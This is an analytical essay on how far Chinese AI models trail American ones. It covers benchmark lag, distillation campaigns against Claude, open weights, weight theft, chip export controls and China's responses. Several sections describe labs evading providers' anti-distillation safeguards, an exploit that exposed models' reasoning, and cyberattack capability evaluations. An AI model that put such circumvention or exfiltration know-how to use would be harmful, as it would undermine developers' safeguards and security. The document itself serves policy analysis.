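Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026 and took third place on the Artificial Analysis index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, and a ranking counts every model separately. If an American company releases three slightly better models, a Chinese model drops three places, but the date when an American model first matched it stays the same.

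Kimi K3's reputation also depended on what people tested. It practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). But it trailed the best American models in a joint evaluation of its hacking skills by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to between 28 and 29. On 41 real flaws in browser software, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. These results were preliminary and covered only hacking, so Kimi K3 may still have been close to the leaders in other fields.

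GLM-5.3 had a similar reception. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described it as close to American models. Two months later, Epoch found it was at least half a year behind. Both descriptions could be fair if models improve little in half a year, so judging the gap also requires knowing how much capability those months represent.

### What a few months are worth

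The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, or 14 by Epoch AI's recent calculation. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag corresponds to 5 points and a seven-month lag to almost 9. Five points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months later.

But when Epoch measured the gap directly, open models that were four months behind trailed by 8 points. The steps between releases probably explain most of the difference. The lag in months is counted from when a leading model passed the follower's level, whereas the gap in points is measured from the follower's level to the newest leading model. When Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5.4 Pro was already 6 points ahead of it, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to almost 8. The lag in months is more useful to a government that wants to know when it will have today's American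 AI, and the gap in points is more useful to one that fears what that AI could do to it now.

Individual scores are also imprecise. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the gap it helps measure. The ranges for American models are skewed in the same direction, so some of the error is probably shared and cancels out, but a difference of a month or two between estimates still means little.

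On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the odds of solving a given task rise about threefold with every 200 points. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task once in twenty attempts, GPT-5.5 should solve it about eight times in twenty. The weaker model might be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success, but the difference is large for work in which every failure has serious consequences.

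How large the gap looks in percentage terms depends heavily on how hard the test is. Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). CAISI measured 96% for GPT-5.5 and 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 78% and 44% on its own unpublished programming test. Models that all score near the top of an easy test can't differ by much, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that tests meant to last for years become too easy within months.

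Like an older atomic bomb, a lagging model may also be strong enough for a particular attack even if a rival has something better. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### What the tests leave out

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or by training it on data that includes the questions. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI, which had committed to its own set of tests beforehand and kept some private, found a gap of eight months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Other errors can overstate the gap. Outside testers may run an open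 model on a service that degrades it, and AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimated the Chinese models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

Release dates don't account for models that companies have built but not yet released. The ChinaTalk article therefore adds about two months to the American lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months while Chinese companies tend to publish theirs quickly. That would make the lag about nine months, but the two months are the writer's personal estimate, and an outsider in Beijing would also have to guess.

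Test scores measure the ability of a single copy of a model and leave out how many copies a country can run. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries had the same model and devoted the same share of their chips to it, the United States could run about 16 times as many copies. More efficient Chinese models might narrow that difference. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though these prices include profit as well as computing costs, and DeepSeek's model got less far in the attack.

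None of these tests measures what armed forces do with AI. Businesses don't always want the newest model. El Financiero names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the American companies that have adopted Chinese models, and describes a San Francisco start-up that cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to one. An army that had built a seven-month-old model into its planning and logistics could be better off than one still negotiating a contract for the latest. Mueller's suggestion that China may be better at putting AGI to use is about this kind of advantage, and benchmarks can't confirm or refute it.

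Errors of this size could matter a great deal. If the leading state needs about six months to exploit a breakthrough, China could respond in time if it were four months behind, but not if it were nine.

### Anxiety and the perceived gap

Leaders may pay little attention to any of these measurements. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argued in December 2026 that anxiety shapes American perceptions of China's position more than benchmarks do. In Washington, she met people who wanted the United States to have a larger lead before slowing its AI development. When she asked how large, nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind over the previous year, but people still described China as catching up or even winning.

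According to Qian, people who fear losing a race pick out evidence that confirms the fear, and they find plenty of it in things other than the models themselves. For example, they point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although it lacks advanced chips to use the power. They also mention prominent researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

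Her evidence for the anxiety itself is thinner, consisting of conversations and published arguments. She also judges each supposed Chinese advantage by whether it would let China overtake the United States at the frontier during a slowdown. A government worried about national power has good reason to consider other advantages too. If Stokes is right that AGI brings power only when a country applies it, factories and widespread adoption matter even if they don't improve a model's test scores.

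If Qian is broadly right, a theory built on expectations can't use the measured lag as a substitute for what leaders expect. American and Chinese leaders might not notice if the lag grew from seven months to nine, but a single dramatic event could change their expectations overnight. When DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Almost two years later, Chinese models were still about half a year behind. Conversely, if an American company demonstrated something startling and kept the model to itself, Chinese leaders might give up hope of catching up, even if the lag had not changed.

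Qian describes Americans overrating China's progress, a mistake that mainly affects the leading state. By Bas and Coe's logic, it could tempt the United States to attack after a breakthrough of its own, but we can infer little from it about Beijing. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap was around 3%, the lowest on record. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to be patient, but intelligence officers may tell the government something different from what the newspaper tells the public.

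## How a follower catches up: distillation, open weights, espionage and its own research

If an American company built a breakthrough model and kept it to itself, Chinese developers could neither train on its answers nor download it. They could still try to steal it or work out how to build something similar. How fast a lagging state could catch up after a rival's breakthrough therefore depends on how it has been keeping up so far, which can't be inferred from the length of its lag.

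### Training on a stronger model's answers

Developers usually make a language model in two phases, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection that includes much of the public internet. In post-training, the developer gives it good solutions to imitate and also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on hard problems and receives a reward for each success.

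To distil a stronger model, a follower sends it questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The most valuable answers include the worked reasoning, because the follower's model can then learn the steps as well as the result. The stronger model can also clean the follower's training data and mark the work of the follower's model. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a model has correctly rewritten a large piece of software in another programming language.

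Reinforcement learning takes more computing power than distillation because the model has to find good solutions by trial and error. In one common method, it writes perhaps eight answers to each question and becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. If all eight are wrong, it learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will get all eight wrong about 96% of the time, so each success takes a lot of computing power. With distillation, the model can train on a stronger model's worked solution right away instead of searching for one.

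American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to an article in the Hindustan Times. A follower that trains on the answers of the resulting models avoids much of this computation. It also needs fewer of its own chips, because the answers are generated on the leader's chips.

A student model may not need many examples. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) cites a model that beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics after training on only 1,000 worked solutions. The experiments in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used answers to 920 problems, and about 15% of those answers were wrong.

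The Hindustan Times reports a larger example, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The newspaper credits a study published in July by the Association for Computational Linguistics. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) appears to be that study. It examined a small Alibaba model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 answers from R1. Both models were Chinese, so the result shows how well distillation can work, but not how much Chinese companies have gained from American models.

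Kim and colleagues also investigated why it works. They distinguish a model's accuracy, its average chance of answering a question correctly in one attempt, from its capability, the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 60.6% to 74.2%, but it did not raise its capability. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 97.2% of them and the trained one 97.0%.

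DeepSeek's distilled version could solve more problems than the original. On a harder competition, it solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the original. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model several times larger. Kim and colleagues then trained another student using only problems that the original model could sometimes solve. This student became more accurate but no more capable. They concluded that distillation adds capability only when the teacher's answers contain knowledge the student lacks.

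The experiments covered only small models and mathematics. If the conclusion holds more widely, a follower gains less from a given teacher model as it approaches that model's ability, and needs the leader to keep releasing better models.

### How much Chinese companies have collected

The Hindustan Times also reports that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which gives a separate count for each company.

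| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover such different periods that the total is hard to interpret. DeepSeek's count is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but on the days Anthropic counted, DeepSeek collected about half as many exchanges a day as Alibaba. Some exchanges also weren't new training examples, since Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean material it already had.

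CNAS puts such numbers in terms of training data. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1. Even the low estimate for February is more than twenty times as large, and the counts in September were far higher. The extra data may not have helped in proportion, because answers to similar questions soon become repetitive.

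Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations. It sells access to the models that it says Chinese companies are copying, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company supports export controls on China. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well Anthropic can defend its lead, which matters to prospective investors. Blaming a rival's success on copying suggests to them that its lead would be longer with government protection. Outsiders also can't inspect Anthropic's traffic to check which company was behind it.

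Similar accusations from others offer some support. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September the FBI and two other American agencies also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. But OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly supported that investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), so the agencies' accusation isn't fully independent confirmation. Beijing rejects the claims and, according to The Korea Times, says many AI companies use distillation.

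Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it seems, because the internet now contains so much text by American chatbots that a model could learn to do this from ordinary training data.

### What losing access would cost

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap between Chinese and American AI could almost double without distillation. The Hindustan Times, which reports his estimate without explaining the method, puts the current gap at three to six months, so his estimate implies a gap of up to about a year.

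The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap, according to 80,000 Hours, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Based on computing power alone, researchers expect China to be about 13 months behind, but the measured lag is six and a half months. If the estimate attributes the whole difference to distillation, it is too high, because some of the difference must come from China's more efficient methods.

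Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. It tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the computing power they need severalfold, but probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat comparable models while using a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of its training, so it can't account for the entire reduction in data.

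Measuring how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without American models' answers. CNAS points out that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. Analysts cannot infer the effect from test scores either. Chinese models do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which might mean that the useful skills are easier to distil, or that Chinese companies care more about them.

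*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, argues that cutting Chinese companies off from distillation would do them little harm. It attributes the big gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts, and says copied answers mainly help the model get started. China also has plenty of experts who could write worked solutions, as American companies already pay people to do. Chinese companies prefer to distil because it is cheaper and less trouble.

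DeepSeek showed that a model can start without a teacher by training a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone. This version scored 71.0% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for the finished R1. But in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a medium-sized model did significantly better on every test after distillation than after reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues' results seem to contradict the claim that reinforcement learning produces the big gains, though their models were trained on only 7,500 problems, far fewer than a leading company would use.

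On any of these views, losing distillation would set China back by months rather than years at the present pace of progress.

Copying can begin almost as soon as the leader releases a model. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. The follower then has to train its own model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after an American release, according to AI Under Heaven.

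In a crisis, a follower could distil the leader's models only if the leader allowed it or failed to keep intruders out. Anthropic says that recent measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but that the effect may not last. Answers that a follower had already collected would still be useful, and Chinese companies could go on learning from one another's models. But a follower couldn't use old answers to copy abilities that only a newer model has. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it has made available to the public.

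A company can also release a model while protecting a particular skill from being copied. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards, and turned to models it thought were less well protected. This protection may be incomplete, since Anthropic has also found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contain little about them.

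### Published weights

Downloading a published model is the fastest way to catch up. A follower can run it on its own servers immediately and then adapt it, as DW explains. The developer can't recall or disable downloaded copies, so they would keep working in a crisis. The download may not include the training code, according to Scientific American, and without that code the follower could still use and modify the model but might not know how to build a better one.

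Adapting a model can produce quick gains. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys what other developers did after DeepSeek published R1 and several smaller models. One of the smaller models scored 55.5% on a mathematics competition. The developer Skywork trained it further and raised its score to 69.8%, about the same as that of a DeepSeek model twice its size.

China can't use open weights to match the best American models, because their developers don't publish the weights. Some American developers do build on Chinese models. The start-up Cursor based its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Open weights help China mainly by letting each Chinese company build on what another has made.

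Companies also change their minds about releasing open models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote an essay in favour of them. By April 2026, Epoch AI reported, Meta was apparently preparing to keep its next model closed, though it planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba was also moving towards closed models, while Baidu had opened its models after DeepSeek's success.

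Developers released open models mostly for commercial reasons. A model that promised a decisive strategic advantage would also be a matter of national security, so its developer would have strong reasons to keep it private, and its government might require it to. A lagging state can rely on the open models it already has, but it would be reckless to expect the leader to publish the one it fears.

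### What a spy could take

Stealing a model's weights would give a state a working copy without having to train it, even if the owner had never released the model. But the leader would keep improving its own version, and a state that didn't understand how the model was made would have to steal the next one too to keep up.

Stolen training methods are less useful at first, because the follower must still pay for a training run. They could be more valuable in the long term, because they would help it build and improve its own models. Stolen plans might reveal which experiments had failed and when the leader expected its next advance. They could also correct a government's beliefs about how far behind it is, making an attack more or less tempting without changing its AI.

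A company's code and plans can leak without any spying. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The release exposed some of the company's technology and internal plans, but not its model weights.

According to Anthropic's September report, a group linked to Russian intelligence stole the complete development software for a military drone's vision system. The group used AI throughout its operations, and within several days it had worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers and learned about a product the company hadn't announced. The case suggests that stolen files may take less time to understand than they once did, though the target was not an AI laboratory. A government that stole a leading model's weights would probably not disclose it,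 so the public record is a poor guide to how often such thefts happen.

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security for model weights. A company at the highest level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies are generally believed to be at level two or three, and that no quick fix would get them to level four or five within a few months. They conclude that a competitor with the skill to use and improve the leader's weights might always be able to catch up by stealing them, which would make any lead short-lived.

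The argument is plausible if the follower is a state with good spies and the leader has neglected security, but "always" goes too far. The thief must gain access to the right machines, get a very large file out without being stopped, and then do the same for later models. A laboratory that expected a dangerous breakthrough could start strengthening its defences years ahead. The ranking also describes companies in 2025, and both sides' abilities will change.

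A follower that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. The weights are a long list of numbers, and the chips must keep them in fast memory and use many of them to produce each word. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which is too large for the memory of any single AI chip. Copying that file over a one-gigabit connection would take a little over two hours, but building a data centre to run thousands of copies of the model would take far longer.

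China is short of such chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies rent much of their computing power abroad, mainly in South-East Asia. Running a stolen American model in somebody else's data centre would risk discovery, so a government would probably have to use chips at home. Those chips might be enough to plan a cyberattack or study how the model works, but a leader running many more copies could still do far more research.

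A follower can steal a model without the leader's permission, and the leader can't take back a copy that has reached Beijing. But the follower's government can't count on a theft succeeding by a particular date, because the leader might close the spies' access as a crisis approached. Further attempts could also alarm the leader, since an intruder who can copy a model may be able to damage it too.

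### Chinese research and its limits

Chinese companies copy, but they also lead the world in research on making models efficient, according to AI Under Heaven. DeepSeek developed a way to compress the data a model keeps in memory while it processes a long text. It also invented a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, and researchers elsewhere now use it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

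China also has plenty of talent. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. More of them now stay in China to work, though American companies compete hard for them. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living.

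Computing power limits what these researchers can do. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than for training the final model, so a company with fewer chips tests fewer ideas. Some ideas also show their full value only in very large models. Epoch AI expects companies with more computing power to innovate at least as fast as those with less, even though scarcity encourages companies to use chips more efficiently.

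A follower can save effort by reproducing an advance after someone else has shown that it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information about how it worked. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. Even if the leader doesn't publish its model, scientists may learn where to look from an announcement or a rumour they believe. They wouldn't get this help if the leader kept even its success secret.

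The computing power needed to match an existing model also falls with time. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that it falls sixtyfold in a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in just under seven months. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, the company would need a year. A critic objects that the estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used computing power very inefficiently. Later developers could easily match those models with less, which may not be true of a model trained efficiently.

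SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that open models take half as long to catch up with each new generation of closed ones. But Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap between China and the United States may be widening. Both could be right if Chinese companies are reproducing each advance faster while American companies are making advances more often.

It is hard to say how independent this research is, because a model's test scores don't show how much of its ability came from its developer's own research. Alibaba used Claude to help design models and build reinforcement learning environments, according to Anthropic, so losing access would also slow some of Alibaba's own research. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treats Kimi K3 as a sign that China can close the gap quickly, but also mentions the accusations of distillation and the smuggling of American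 chips. Caixin Global reports that the American investigators allege Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

The leader can't stop a follower's research by changing its own release policy. It can slow that research by denying the follower chips. But a follower with scientists and some computing power still has a chance of reaching a capability that the leader has never shown to anyone, though it may take much longer than copying would.

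### Being second and being safe

Some of China's most successful technology founders think imitation makes it hard to take the lead. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that unless the country closed the gap between originality and imitation, "China will forever be a follower." Two years later Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. In the Chinese outlet LatePost's paraphrase, he said distillation could keep narrowing the gap but that "it will be difficult to truly surpass" the leaders. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. The company can afford this because its other businesses make money.

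Zhang may have had other motives. The Information, an American news site, reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. And ByteDance had banned distillation of closed models as early as 2023, so the announcement was less of a change than it seemed. But others in China share the concern. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts."

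Liang and Zhang want to overtake their competitors, but a government that mainly fears domination does not need to overtake the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability and, like Delaney, doubt that any single step would be decisive. A decisive strategic advantage might require the leader to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. A follower that always stayed two levels behind would then be safe from domination by the leader, even though it never caught up.

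They add that military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which AI can't produce quickly. This supports the view that coming second is tolerable, but it doesn't help a follower that can't be sure of staying close behind.

Suppose the leader releases every model up to level 15, and the follower copies each one soon afterwards. The leader then keeps its next models private and continues to level 30. A follower that had only copied would be stuck near level 15 unless its spies succeeded or its scientists learned to do the work themselves. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who can't overtake the boat while it is towing him. He would also fall behind if the rope were cut, as the follower does when the leader stops releasing its models.

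Zhang's policy therefore has a security advantage that he may not have intended. ByteDance is further behind today, but American companies have less power to lengthen its lag. If two states are each six months behind and the leader stops releasing its models, the state that does its own research can expect to stay roughly six months behind. The state that depends on copying must expect to fall much further behind, and has more reason to consider sabotage or an attack. The leader might see no difference between the two states until it stopped releasing its models.

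China is somewhere between these cases. If Khan is right, losing distillation could almost double its lag, but China could still follow. Chinese leaders may not know how large the effect would be, because companies accused of copying have good reason to tell their own government, as well as foreigners, that they did the work themselves. Officials who believed them would expect to recover easily if America withheld a model, and might discover only afterwards how much their companies had relied on distillation.

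## How China has responded to export controls and closed models

Since October 2022 the United States has repeatedly made it harder for China to catch up in AI. If the hope of catching up restrains a lagging state, China should have become more willing to use force whenever that hope faded. The last four years are the closest thing to a test of this idea, though a rough one, because Washington also loosened its controls at times and never blocked every route to catching up at once.

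### Chip controls since 2022

The original controls stopped American companies from selling China their most advanced AI chips. China could not easily make its own because, as 80,000 Hours explains, only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. In December 2024 the American government also banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16% of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, made in 2026 use Chinese memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. A memory stockpile resembles Japan's oil reserve in 1941 more than chips already running in a data centre do, because it shrinks as factories use it.

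The US then loosened its controls in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which stayed off-limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* suggests that officials hoped limited sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips without giving up the American lead.

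Under a rule published in January 2026, US officials review each licence application individually instead of presuming that they will refuse it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number of chips sold for use in the United States. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

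Many of these chips didn't reach China, partly because Beijing held them back. In January Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. In May ten companies had American permission to buy but pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Sales eventually began, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers. But in November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

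Washington tightened its controls again on 16 November, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because it saw a high risk that buyers there would divert them to China. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), data centres anywhere in the world will also need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power from such chips to companies based in China.

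The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. It gave no reason, but CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* connects the decision to growing scrutiny of the company's Chinese business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for these sales, had just resigned over a personal scandal. He returned within two weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions on older chips were needed. In early December, American rules still allowed approved Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia wasn't supplying it.

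### The gap in computing power

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China before the November rule took effect. At that point China had five main sources of computing power. The table's forecasts for renting and smuggling come from the Institute for Progress, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

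| Source | Scale | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American chips sold under licence | About 880,000 approved by May 2026 | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| American graphics cards made for gaming and design | More than a million bought in 2026 | Just below the limits in the export rules |
| Data centres rented abroad | Nearly a third of the total forecast for the end of 2027 | Large users need an American licence |
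| Smuggled chips | 7% of the same forecast | Congress is investigating |
| Chinese-made chips | Roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2027 | Short of fast memory |

If those shares applied today and China lost all its rented and smuggled computing power, it would keep about 60% of what it has, and the American advantage would grow from 16 to 1 to about 27 to 1. This would delay China's catch-up by only a few months at most, because the computing power needed to match any given model falls quickly. If it falls tenfold a year, China would need just under three months longer to match each American model. If it falls sixtyfold, China would need about a month and a half longer. The loss would have a greater effect on running models, because China could run only 60% as many copies.

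The effect will depend on enforcement, which has worked before. When Washington threatened to limit the AI chips it let Malaysia buy, the Malaysian government made exporters apply for a permit before sending such chips abroad. China's server purchases from Malaysia and Singapore afterwards dropped by roughly four-fifths. According to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, the November rule has already slowed the development of some Chinese models.

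### Models that are harder to copy

American companies have also tried to make distillation harder. In August 2026 they discovered an exploit that had let Chinese companies see their models' reasoning as well as their answers, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved to stop it. The Hindustan Times also reports that Anthropic now charges for requests its models refuse, which makes failed attempts at distillation expensive. Anthropic might lose 5–7% of its revenue through its new measures, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously.

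Anthropic says it has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but even a 99% cut may leave them something useful. The company had counted roughly 190 million exchanges in 2026, and 1% of those would be 1.9 million. At Nathan Lambert's low estimate of the length of such exchanges, they would contain about 18 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as the worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1. But answers are less useful without the reasoning behind them, and newer models may need far more examples.

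On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities." Beijing called such accusations unfounded and said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry, according to The Korea Times. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the newspaper that the allegations are still contested. She thinks that after working so hard to control chips, Washington is finding that it may also have to treat the outputs of American models as a form of technology transfer.

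Outsiders cannot distil the Mythos models that Anthropic has kept from the public. 80,000 Hours describes the original Mythos as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. Even without distillation, it expects China to have an equally good model within months. Matching Mythos would be better evidence of China's own research than matching a model that Chinese companies could query. If China doesn't match it by then, Chinese leaders will have their first clear sign that they can fall behind a closed model.

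### China's response

China's strongest retaliation has been economic. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to wider chip controls. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, and expanded the controls in October.

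These measures helped push Washington into backing down. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in South Korea in late October 2025, and China then suspended the minerals ban for a year. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting the minerals. A lagging state that uses trade pressure to keep catching up loses much less than it would by attacking the leader.

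The November rule endangered the bargain. China's commerce ministry said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). A week later the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027, keeping its leverage but choosing not to use it yet. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that general licensing requirements and a ban on exports for American military use remain in force (Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)).

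Xi relied on diplomacy instead. He met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November, two days after Washington announced the rule, and told him the next day that they should manage their disagreements "to prevent conflicts from escalating." NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis. She believes Chinese officials blame the latest controls on divisions within the Trump administration and see the president as their best hope of preventing more. If she is right, they may think diplomacy could still work, as Washington has already reversed its policy on the H200 once.

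Chinese companies found ways around the controls while their government bargained. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. In another case, smugglers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand. According to Hindustan Times' *China says 'not aware of specifics'*, Huang admitted to Congress in December that smugglers had got Nvidia chips into China, and the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it didn't know the specifics.

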